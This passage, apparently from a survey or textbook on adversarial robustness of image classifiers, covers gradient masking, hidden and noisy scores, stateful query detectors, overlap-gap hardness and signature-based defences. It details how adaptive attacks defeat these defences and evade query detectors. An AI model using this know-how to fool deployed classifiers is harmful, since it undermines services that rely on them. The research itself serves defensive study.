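Only one of the six figures fell, and the guided attack took longer with the wider noise on all three collections. Cullen and colleagues suggest that attacks did become easier, but that the certificates also became more cautious, which would hide the effect in these percentages. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. The researchers also chose the attack settings separately for each noise width, and they didn't report how long a step the attack could take before the label changed, which is the quantity the inference is about.

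## Can a classifier hide the signal that a gradual search follows?

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the best certified classifiers guarantee robustness on only about a third of CIFAR-10 images. For the rest, a fooling input may exist, and the defender can only hope that no attacker finds it. An attacker needs a signal to guide the search, so the defender can break the gradient, hide, distort or add noise to the scores, or refuse to answer anyone who seems to be searching.

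### Broken gradients

Suppose a classifier rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16/255 before it computes its scores. A tiny change almost always leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. But a change of 8/255 can move most values to the next multiple, so fooling inputs can still exist. An attacker with full access can compute the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. Because the rounded image is close to the original, this gradient is usually good enough to follow.

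This is gradient masking, which arose by accident in the ballot classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three causes that a defender can build in, and a remedy for each:

- A step such as rounding has no useful slope. The attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Randomness changes the gradient on every run. The attacker averages over many runs.
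- A very long chain of computation makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables that avoid the chain.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine uncertified defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, all supposedly robust to attackers with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The remaining two used adversarial training and kept 47% and 15%, the second against perturbations limited to half the size, so a usable gradient does not guarantee robustness either.

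Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking. One is that an attack doesn't succeed more often with a larger budget, even though the larger budget allows every fooling input that the smaller one does. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports such an irregularity in one of its ballot classifiers. Another sign is that attacks without gradient access beat those that use the gradient. Many developers came to assume that a defence with none of the five signs was free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences mask gradients without showing the signs.

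A more recent case shows how much a standard test can miss. The defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss around an image and found a landscape full of spikes, which became much smoother when they fixed the random numbers. They then adapted an attack to the defence one step at a time. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images with a budget of 8/255:

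| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a copy that combines predictions by a simple average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

One of their other attacks started with three times the true budget and shrank it in stages, the form of continuation that Croce and Hein used for the ℓ₁ norm. This lowered accuracy from 16.4% to 15.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.8% to 16.0% on CIFAR-100. These drops, about one image in 100, are well within the variation between runs. The attack had already used other means to remove most of the landscape's spikes, which easing seems naturally suited to handle.

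Attacks need checking too. In an earlier version of the same evaluation, the defence's developer found a bug that let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size.

Some defences of this type hold up much better than others. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification to try to remove the attacker's changes. One compressor had masked its gradients, and its accuracy collapsed under adapted attacks. Two that produce realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy. Against one of these two, attacks that used the true gradient were the strongest or close to it, as we would expect if the gradient were sound. However, a substitute gradient sometimes worked better at a budget of 16/255, so some masking may remain.

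Other defences clean the image with a diffusion model. *Auto-ART* cites work showing that earlier tests of these defences computed the gradient incorrectly, and concludes that no single procedure yet detects masking in every kind of system. Zhang and colleagues think that breaking a defence now mostly requires careful use of known techniques. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which AI agents try to break published image defences by themselves.

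### Hiding the scores

An attacker without access to the network can't repair the network's gradient, but can estimate it from the output scores. A defender can prevent this by returning only the top label. In the 2018 attacks by Ilyas and colleagues, withholding the scores raised the median number of queries more than 200-fold.

Better attacks have since made hidden scores much less of an obstacle. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, ran five targeted attacks on undefended networks. The table gives the median number of queries for the fastest attack of each kind on three of their four image collections:

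| Images | With scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 760 | 957 |
| Traffic signs | 2,994 | 3,968 |
| ImageNet | 3,066 | 12,625 |

The fastest label-only attack was gradual, but it had an easier task than the attack with scores. It only had to keep the typical size of its changes across the image below 0.05, while the attack with scores had to keep every change below 0.05. Hiding scores therefore slows an attack by more than the table shows, but probably by far less than the factor of 200 from 2018.

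Hiding the scores also hurts honest users. They can no longer tell whether the classifier is 51% or 99% confident in an answer, so they don't know which images a person should check.

### The price of noise

A defender can also randomize the classifier's answers. Suppose an attacker has two candidate images, and the classifier labels the first "dog" in 50% of queries and the second in 51%. The second is the better image to continue from, but the attacker can't tell this from a few queries to each.

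If the attacker sends each candidate n times, the observed share of "dog" answers varies by about 0.5/√n from one batch to the next. The difference between two such shares varies by √2 times as much, or about 0.71/√n. To keep the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference at 5%, the attacker should act only on an observed difference of at least 1.96 times this amount. To pass that bar 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 times larger, which makes 2.8 times in all. Setting 2.8 × 0.71/√n equal to the true difference d gives

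n ≈ 3.92/d²

Select Statistics, a consultancy, publishes the exact formula, which also allows for shares other than 50%. It gives these numbers:

| Shares to tell apart | Queries per candidate |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 384 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |
| 50% and 50.1% | 3.9 million |

When the difference is ten times smaller, the attacker needs about 100 times as many queries, so a search that moves in small steps needs many more queries overall. Raising the share from 50% to 60% in one step takes one comparison at 384 queries per candidate. Doing it in ten steps of one point each takes ten comparisons at about 39,000 queries per candidate, or roughly 1,000 times as many queries in total.

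The same rule applies to noisy scores. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the attacker needs about 15.7 × σ²/d² queries per candidate, so doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries.

These figures are the numbers of queries needed to be fairly sure about each comparison, but an attacker can make progress with less certainty. With 1,000 queries per candidate, a fortieth as many, the attacker picks the better of the 50% and 51% images about two times in three, which is enough to move the search forward on average. The attacker can also take larger steps where the landscape allows it. So the formula shows how the number of queries grows, but it isn't a lower limit on how many an attack needs.

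Randomness can even make a system less safe. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that defences should avoid randomness where possible if the attacker has full access. One reason is that an attacker can submit the same image until the classifier gets it wrong. If a randomised classifier mislabels an image 10% of the time, ten submissions give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one success. A classifier without randomness would mislabel the image either every time or never. Lucas and colleagues also find that removing the randomness makes a defence easier to test without weakening one that is truly robust.

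### Scores that mislead

An attacker can average away random noise, but not an error that is the same every time. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. For each image, their program computes the true gradient of the margin between the top two labels, then searches for altered probabilities whose gradient points as far away from the true one as possible. The search keeps the top label the same and limits the total change in the probabilities.

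They tried untargeted attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with at most 1,000 queries per image. The table compares four of the attacks, with the norm of the budget in brackets:

| | No defence | Noise on the image | Noise on the scores | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack (ℓ∞) | 99.4% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 30.7% |
| SignAttack (ℓ∞) | 99.0% | 66.5% | 38.8% | 14.5% |
| Bandit (ℓ₂) | 82.7% | 11.6% | 12.5% | 0.9% |
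| BruSLeAttack (ℓ₀) | 79.8% | 82.9% | 68.6% | 38.6% |
| Accuracy lost on unaltered images | – | 1 point | 0.6 points | 0 |

Gradient confusion did best here, though two older defences beat it against several attacks on an ImageNet vision transformer. The noise lowered accuracy for honest users by up to one point on CIFAR-10 and up to 1.8 points on ImageNet. Adding the noise to the image didn't hinder BruSLeAttack at all.

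Gradient confusion harms honest users in a different way, by distorting the probabilities they receive. On ImageNet, the changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, which means that 29 percentage points of probability moved from some labels to others. A label with a probability of 90% could be reported at 61%. Adding noise to the scores changed the probabilities less than half as much. The distortion doesn't affect users who need only the label, but the defender could protect those users by hiding the scores altogether. Gradient confusion also adds about 15% to the time per query.

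Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the slope the attacker saw was on average 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. A step that is 27 degrees off still makes 89% of the intended progress. At that angle, an attack that tries small random changes and keeps those that seem to help makes the wrong decision about 15% of the time (27 out of 180). That seems too little to explain a fall from 99.4% to 30.7%, so the search may go badly wrong on some images despite the moderate average. On ten ImageNet images, the average angle ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, and at 84 degrees hardly any signal is left.

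The query counts also suggest that the search gets stuck rather than slows down. Successful Square Attack runs took an average of 112 queries without the defence and 11 with it, so against the defence the attack seems to succeed almost at once or not at all. Continuation methods address the problem of getting stuck, but Javeri and colleagues did not test a gradual attack.

They did test two attacks meant to overcome defences, on the vision transformer, and the better one succeeded on 30.1% of images. This is only weak evidence that the defence works. One of the attacks averages the answers to repeated queries, which can't help when the defence always gives the same answer to the same query. The ordinary ℓ∞ Square Attack had already reached 33.8% on the same network, so if the budgets were the same, neither adapted attack was an improvement. An attacker can also ignore the scores and use only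 the top label, which gradient confusion never changes. On CIFAR-10, the fastest label-only attack in the tests by Li and colleagues needed a median of 957 queries.

### Watching for a search

The simplest limit on use is a cap on the number of queries. A cap of 1,000 did little in the tests above, where Square Attack fooled an undefended network on nearly every image. It would do more against targeted attacks that rely only on labels. But because a cap applies to each account, an attacker can get around it by opening several.

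A defender can instead look for the long runs of nearly identical images that a gradual attack sends, especially near the boundary, where it compares small changes. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed storing each user's past queries and comparing each new image with the 50 most similar earlier ones. They measured similarity with a neural network, so that a slightly shifted or rotated copy would still count as similar. They set the detection threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 training images.

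Two gradual attacks that use only the classifier's labels still succeeded every time, but one set off 6,377 alarms in 325,200 queries and the other set off 288 in 14,720. Both rates are about one alarm per 51 queries, which is close to the maximum because the detector needs 50 earlier images for a comparison and clears its memory after each alarm. If every alarm closes an account, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts for one image. Even after Chen and colleagues adapted the attacks to their detector, the attacks set off at least 100 alarms on average.

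Blacklight, the detector by Li and colleagues, compares each image with recent queries from all users, so changing accounts doesn't help an attacker. To make this fast, it reduces each image to 50 short codes, each computed from a small strip of coarsely rounded colour values. It flags an image if more than 25 of its codes match those of one earlier image. In tests on four image collections, it detected all five attacks every time. Most took two to seven queries to detect, and the slowest took up to 48.

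Li and colleagues then had the service reject flagged queries instead of closing accounts, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. With the older detector, between 78% and 100% of attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded under the same rule, because it flags fewer than 2% of an attack's queries and the attacker can use the rest. Rejecting single queries also harms honest users less, because they lose one answer to a false alarm instead of their account.

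Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. For a service with a million queries a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 false alarms. The rate also depends heavily on what honest users send. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, mixed 5,000 ordinary images with 2,000 stills from fixed cameras, which look much alike. They hid the first 50 queries of an attack among them. These are averages over five attacks:

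| Detector | Attack queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries flagged, ImageNet | False alarms, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for this test | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills. Its false alarm rate would be much lower on a service whose users don't submit such images, and higher on one that mostly serves security cameras.

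The new detector groups similar images, then checks whether the classifier's score for each group's first label drifts over time. The score drifts during an attack because each query builds on the answers to earlier ones. The test in the table made this check easier than it would be in practice, because Lee and colleagues shuffled the stills, which removed any natural drift, such as a change in daylight. In a second test, the detector flagged none of 100 sequences of successive stills. Even so, 6% false alarms would be far too many for a busy service.

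Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain why a detector based on similarity alone must trade missed attacks against false alarms. Some pairs of honest images are as similar as some pairs of attack queries, so a threshold that catches those attack queries also flags the honest images. Hooda et al. prove a limit on the detection rate for a given rate of false alarms. In their measurements with up to a million images, catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) therefore examines the whole history of queries instead of comparing images in pairs.

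Adapted attacks have defeated some of these detectors. Li and colleagues tried several countermeasures against Blacklight and found that it still detected every attack that succeeded. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* later reported a version of its attack that Blacklight never detected. As with masked gradients, the developers' own tests were too weak. Lee and colleagues report that their detector withstands one of the known adapted attacks, but it is too new to have been tested against many others.

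A detector is also limited to the queries that reach the service. An attacker can use a different classifier that they control to build a fooling image, then submit only the finished image. This works less reliably than a search on the real target, but it leaves no pattern of queries, and Chen and colleagues say their method cannot detect it.

### Landscape and price

A measure changes the landscape, rather than only making it harder to search, if it would still protect against an attacker with exact gradients, true scores and unlimited queries. Masked gradients, hidden scores, noisy or misleading scores, query caps and detectors would offer no protection against such an attacker, because they leave the decision regions unchanged.

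Making an attack take more effort can still protect a service whose attackers have little to gain. This protection is harder to rely on for long, because it lasts only until someone finds an easier method. Detection is the strongest of these measures while it works, because rejected queries return no signal. But it requires the classifier to stay behind a service that the defender controls, since the defender can't monitor queries to an attacker's own copy.

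Adversarial training changes the landscape, which is why adversarially trained classifiers kept some of their accuracy when Athalye and colleagues attacked them with full access. Cleaning an image before classification can also change the landscape, and the realistic compressors in *Keep It Real* seem to do so.

Noise can hide the signal or change the decision regions, depending on where the defender adds it. Noise on the scores doesn't change the regions, and an attacker who averages enough answers recovers the original scores. If the noise is on the image, averaging gives the smoothed scores that randomised smoothing uses. If the defender returns the majority label among many noisy copies, the answers hardly vary and hide very little, but the classifier can certify some of them as robust.

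## Can fooling inputs be made provably hard to find?

Instead of hiding the signal, a defender would ideally prove that no efficient search can find fooling inputs, even with exact gradients and a copy of the classifier. No one has proved this for image classifiers so far, but researchers have proved similar results for other problems where solutions do exist. Some of these results concern random optimisation problems whose good solutions lie far apart, and others concern classifiers built so that an attacker would have to forge a digital signature to fool them.

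### Good solutions with a gap between them

*The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) uses number partitioning as a running example. The problem is to split N random numbers into two groups with totals as nearly equal as possible. If the numbers come from a standard normal distribution, the best split typically leaves a difference of about √N × 2⁻ᴺ, which is about 10⁻²⁹ for 100 numbers.

Efficient methods fall far short of this. Karmarkar and Karp's well-known 1982 method puts the two largest numbers in opposite groups, replaces them with their difference, and repeats. Given 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, it ends with a difference of 2, although 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4 would split them evenly.

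An almost perfect split is little help in finding a better one. Moving one number to the other group changes the difference by twice that number, and the smallest of 100 such numbers is typically around 0.01 in size. Once the difference is down to a millionth, moving any one number almost always makes it much larger. To improve the split, we have to move several numbers at once, in a combination whose effects happen to cancel almost exactly.

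We call a split of 100 numbers good if its difference is below 10 × 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²². There are more than ten million good splits, and we can estimate how far apart they are by counting pairs. About 5 × 10⁴² pairs of splits differ in the placement of exactly ten numbers, and the chance that both splits in such a pair are good is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so we expect about 0.004 such pairs in which both are good. Including pairs that differ in fewer than ten numbers raises the total only to about 0.005, so almost certainly no two good splits differ in ten numbers or fewer. Most pairs of good splits differ in about 50 numbers.

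This is the overlap gap property. A problem has it if, for some distances ν₁ < ν₂, any two near-optimal solutions are either at most ν₁ or at least ν₂ apart, and some pairs are far apart. In the example, ν₁ is 0 and ν₂ is 11, because two good splits are either identical or differ in at least 11 numbers.

### Why a stable algorithm cannot cross the gap

The gap stops a search that moves in small steps from one good solution to another. A search that passes through bad solutions could still succeed, so the proof instead changes the problem gradually, as a continuation method does, and tracks how an algorithm's answer changes. An algorithm is stable if a small change to the problem makes only a small change to its answer.

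Suppose there are 1,000 numbers to split, and changing one of them alters a stable algorithm's answer in at most 50 places. Suppose also that any two good solutions differ in either at most 100 places or at least 200, even when they belong to different problems in the sequence below.

1. Take two unrelated lists of random numbers, A and B. Turn A into B by replacing one number at a time, which gives 1,001 lists in all.
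2. Run the algorithm on every list, and count how many places each answer differs from the answer to A.
3. For A itself, the count is 0. For B, it must be at least 200 if both answers are good, because good solutions to unrelated problems are never close. (Researchers have to prove this separately for each type of problem.)
4. The count changes by at most 50 from one list to the next. It therefore cannot jump from 100 or less to 200 or more, and for some list it must fall strictly between 100 and 200.
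5. No good solution lies in that range, so the algorithm has failed on at least one list.

The theorem doesn't rule out all continuation methods, because a gradual attack starts from an easy problem, while the lists in this proof are all equally hard. It does show that as a problem changes, its solution cannot always change in small steps.

Researchers have used the property to rule out several kinds of algorithm, though not all of them for every problem. Gamarnik's survey and his later article, *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025), include these:

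- local algorithms, which decide each part of the answer from a small neighbourhood of the problem
- low-degree polynomials, which compute each part with a formula that multiplies only a limited number of the problem's values together
- approximate message passing, which repeatedly updates its estimate of each unknown from its estimates of the others
- Boolean circuits with few layers
- some quantum algorithms
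- Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise

Langevin dynamics is the method closest to an attack on a classifier. The proof covers only runs of limited length, because two runs on nearly identical problems can diverge exponentially fast, and the method may no longer be stable after enough steps.

For number partitioning, comparing two solutions at a time shows a gap only when the required difference is very small, below about 2⁻ᴺᐟ². Comparing more solutions at once extends the result to larger differences. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) uses a different method to show that no polynomial-time algorithm, stable or not, can do much better than Karmarkar and Karp's method, assuming that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids of points are hard in the worst case. A polynomial-time algorithm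 is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The table shows how these results compare for large N, leaving out the factor √N:

| Difference between the groups | What is known |
|---|---|
| About 2⁻ᴺ | The best split achieves this |
| Well below 2 to the power −√(N log N) | Stable algorithms fail |
| 2 to the power −(log N)³, or slightly smaller | All polynomial-time algorithms fail, if the assumption holds |
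| 2 to the power −(log N)², up to a constant in the exponent | Karmarkar and Karp's method achieves this |

### An easy problem with the same gap

Some problems that have the gap can still be solved efficiently, as Li and Schramm (2024) showed in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*. Some researchers had treated the gap as evidence that a problem is hard for every efficient algorithm, not only stable ones, because for many random problems it appears close to the point where every known efficient method fails.

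Their example is finding the shortest path between two points in a random network. Two nearly shortest paths are either identical or share very few links. If they shared half their links and then separated, they would form a short loop near one of the endpoints, and such loops are rare in these networks. The problem therefore has an overlap gap, but an algorithm taught in introductory courses solves it. The algorithm lists every point one link away from the start, then every point two links away, and continues until it reaches the destination.

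This method succeeds because it is unstable. Removing one link can make it return a completely different path, so its answer can jump across the gap. An attacker can also jump, for example by restarting from a different photograph.

Li and Schramm also found that the gap rules out only stable algorithms that almost never fail, because the proof needs the algorithm to succeed on every problem in a long sequence. An algorithm that fails on even 1% of 1,001 problems fails about ten times, and it could cross the gap at any of those failures. For shortest paths, a polynomial of fixed degree D must fail with a probability of at least about 2 to the power −D, up to a constant in the exponent. But if the degree can grow slowly with the size of the network, a polynomial finds the links on nearly shortest paths with a probability that approaches 1. An attacker doesn't need an algorithm that almost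 never fails, because fooling a classifier on half of all images would be enough.

Two months later, another paper partly repaired this weakness. Li and Schramm report that for many problems it rules out low-degree polynomials with even a moderate chance of success, as long as the gap is almost certain to be present. The shortest-path problem may be an exception because the gap is absent somewhat more often and there are relatively few near-optimal solutions, while many of the problems believed to be hard have exponentially many. But nobody has a general rule for telling which problems with a gap are hard. Researchers already knew of another exception, solving random equations in which each variable is 0 or 1, but had mostly dismissed it because its algebraic structure allows a special shortcut.

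### From random problems to a trained classifier

The theorems describe what almost always happens for large problems drawn from a known distribution, but a trained classifier is a single object whose weights depend on its data and training. The pair count for number partitioning relied on knowing the exact probability that two splits are both good, and nobody has a formula for the probability that two altered images both fool a trained network.

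Random weights aren't enough to make fooling inputs hard to find either. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied networks that choose between two labels by the sign of the output. They proved that one step along the gradient is very likely to change the label. If the input has d numbers and length √d, a step of length about 1 is enough. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2% of the input's length. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, extended the result to networks of any large width, with more layers and many types of unit. The output changes almost linearly along the gradient, so a search can follow the gradient all the way to a fooling input.

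The nearest result in the other direction concerns collisions, pairs of different inputs that give the same output. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies a random layer whose inputs and outputs are all +1 or −1. With ordinary units that switch once, from −1 to +1, collisions are easy to find when the layer has few outputs compared with inputs. An algorithm can choose two inputs that push every unit well past its switching point, so both produce all +1s.

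Benedetti and colleagues then use units that switch back and forth many times as their input rises. If the switching points cover a wide enough range, pairs of colliding inputs have an overlap gap. They prove that an online algorithm, which chooses the inputs one entry at a time and never revises a choice, has an exponentially small chance of finding two colliding inputs that are far apart. Gradient attacks revise every pixel at every step, so this proof doesn't cover them. Finding a collision also differs from fooling a classifier, because the attacker can choose both inputs and wants them to produce the same output.

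An earlier paper from the same team, *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025), looks for two sets of weights that give the same labels to the same data. It derives a gap and also tests message-passing attacks. The attacks stopped working even before the point where the theory predicts a gap, which suggests that the problem becomes hard earlier than the theory can show.

Both papers assume that each input entry can take only two values. If entries could vary continuously, collisions would be trivial to find in a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, because some changes to the input would leave every weighted sum unchanged. Image colour values are discrete, but their 256 levels give an attacker far more freedom than two.

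No published study appears to have measured the overlap gap property in a trained image classifier, or to have trained a classifier to have it. The connectivity experiments give indirect evidence against the property. They repeatedly found continuous paths of fooling images from one image to another. Along such a path, the distance from the first image takes every value between zero and the distance between the two endpoints, so there is no gap in the distances. But the paths that stayed within a perturbation budget were all on networks with ordinary training, so an adversarially trained classifier could still have a gap within its budget.

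Researchers could test this directly by collecting many fooling images near one photograph and looking for a range of distances that never occurs between them. Like the connectivity experiments, this test would be limited to images that some attack had found. Even good evidence that most fooling images are isolated wouldn't show that they are hard to find. Gamarnik describes a problem, the symmetric binary perceptron, in which nearly every solution is isolated from all the others. Algorithms can still solve its easier versions, apparently by finding rare, atypical solutions.

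### Robustness that rests on a signature

Cryptographers routinely rely on problems that have solutions nobody can find in a reasonable time. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses digital signatures, which rely on such problems, to protect a classifier. A signature scheme has a private key, which produces a signature for a message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Without the private key, producing a valid signature for a new message should take an impractical amount of computation.

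Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary inputs, but an attacker can raise this to 90% by changing a few bits of each input. Garg and colleagues change the task so that every input comes with a signature and a public key:

1. Whoever creates the input generates a new pair of keys and signs the input with the private one.
2. The creator attaches the signature and the public key. An error-correcting code stores the public key with so much repetition that a limited number of changes cannot turn it into a different key.
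3. The classifier recovers the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier labels the input as before. If not, it rejects the input.

An attacker who changes the input makes the old signature invalid and cannot forge a new one. Signing the changed input with a different private key would mean replacing the public key too, which takes more changes than the budget allows. Changing only the signature achieves nothing, because the original input keeps its label. An attacker with limited computation therefore cannot raise the error rate noticeably above 5%.

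Fooling inputs still exist, and an attacker with unlimited computation could find them by trying every possible signature. The signature is short, so replacing it uses little of the budget, and the error rate goes back to 90%. A 128-bit signature has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

A signature with 127 correct bits fails the check just like a random one, so a search gets no signal that it is getting closer. The security of the scheme depends on this. Unlike gradient masking, the protection doesn't depend on keeping anything about the classifier secret, because an attacker who knows its whole program still has no gradient to follow.

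Rejecting inputs isn't always an option, for example when a car has to respond to a traffic sign. Garg and colleagues give a second construction for a classifier that must always choose between two labels, 0 and 1. Each input carries many copies of a signature, which is valid if the label is 1 and invalid if it is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling every copy, which takes more changes than the attacker is allowed, and can turn a 0 into a 1 only by forging a signature. An attacker with limited computation almost never succeeds, while one with unlimited computation can turn every 0 into a 1 and make the classifier wrong half the time.

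They also prove a converse. If fooling inputs exist but no efficient attacker can find them, then some problems must have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, even in typical cases. Fooling inputs are easy to check because anyone can quickly measure their distance from the original and run the classifier. Any defence of this kind therefore has to rely on a computationally hard problem.

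### When the hardness works against the defender

Computational hardness can also stop a developer from finding a robust classifier in the first place. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known classifiers are so easy to fool:

- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much data.
- There is enough data, but finding one takes too much computation.
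- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

They construct a task where the third reason applies to a large class of learning methods. The ordinary version is easy to learn with a simple classifier, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust one. But any method that learns only from averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs an exponential number of steps to find a robust classifier.

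A follow-up with Lee, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), replaces the restriction to averages with a cryptographic assumption. The classifier must distinguish truly random bit strings from strings made by a generator whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key. The generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so a random string is almost always far from all of its outputs. Someone with the key can therefore build a classifier that withstands very large changes to the input, but an efficient learner without the key does little better than guessing.

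Now suppose each string comes with an extra number that reveals its label. An ordinary learner uses that number to classify almost everything correctly. An attacker can easily defeat the resulting classifier by changing the number slightly, because the learner has nothing else to rely on. A robust classifier exists, but the developer cannot find it.

Both kinds of hardness can occur in the same task. Garg and colleagues add signatures to a task like this one, where an attacker with unlimited computation can fool any classifier that an efficient learner produces. The signatures still protect the classifier against attackers with limited computation.

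### What images and text lack

A photograph of a cat doesn't come with a signature. A camera could add one, but even harmless edits, such as cropping or compression, would invalidate it. The classifier would then reject the edited photograph because it couldn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Correcting a spelling mistake in a signed message causes the same problem.

In Garg and colleagues' construction, anyone can also generate new keys and sign an altered photograph. The proof excludes this only because replacing the public key changes more bits than the attacker is allowed to change. That limit makes sense if an attacker is tampering with someone else's signed input. It offers little protection to a service that accepts images from the public, because the service never sees the original and cannot tell how much has changed. Spammers, likewise, can sign the messages they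 write. To prevent this, the service would have to accept signatures only from people or devices it trusts, and it would then rely more on that trust than on the classifier.

Image classifiers also tend to give partial credit because developers train them by gradient descent, which requires scores that change gradually as the weights change. The same calculations usually make the scores change gradually with the pixels too. A signature check, by contrast, must treat a near miss the same as a random guess. A developer could add such a check to a network, but it would need a signature in the image to verify, and the features that distinguish a cat from a dog don't provide one.

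Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can have this kind of robustness without added signatures. As a less ambitious use of the idea, they suggest certificates that cover only attackers with limited computation. These might guarantee a larger distance for the same classifier than existing certificates, which hold against attackers with unlimited computation.
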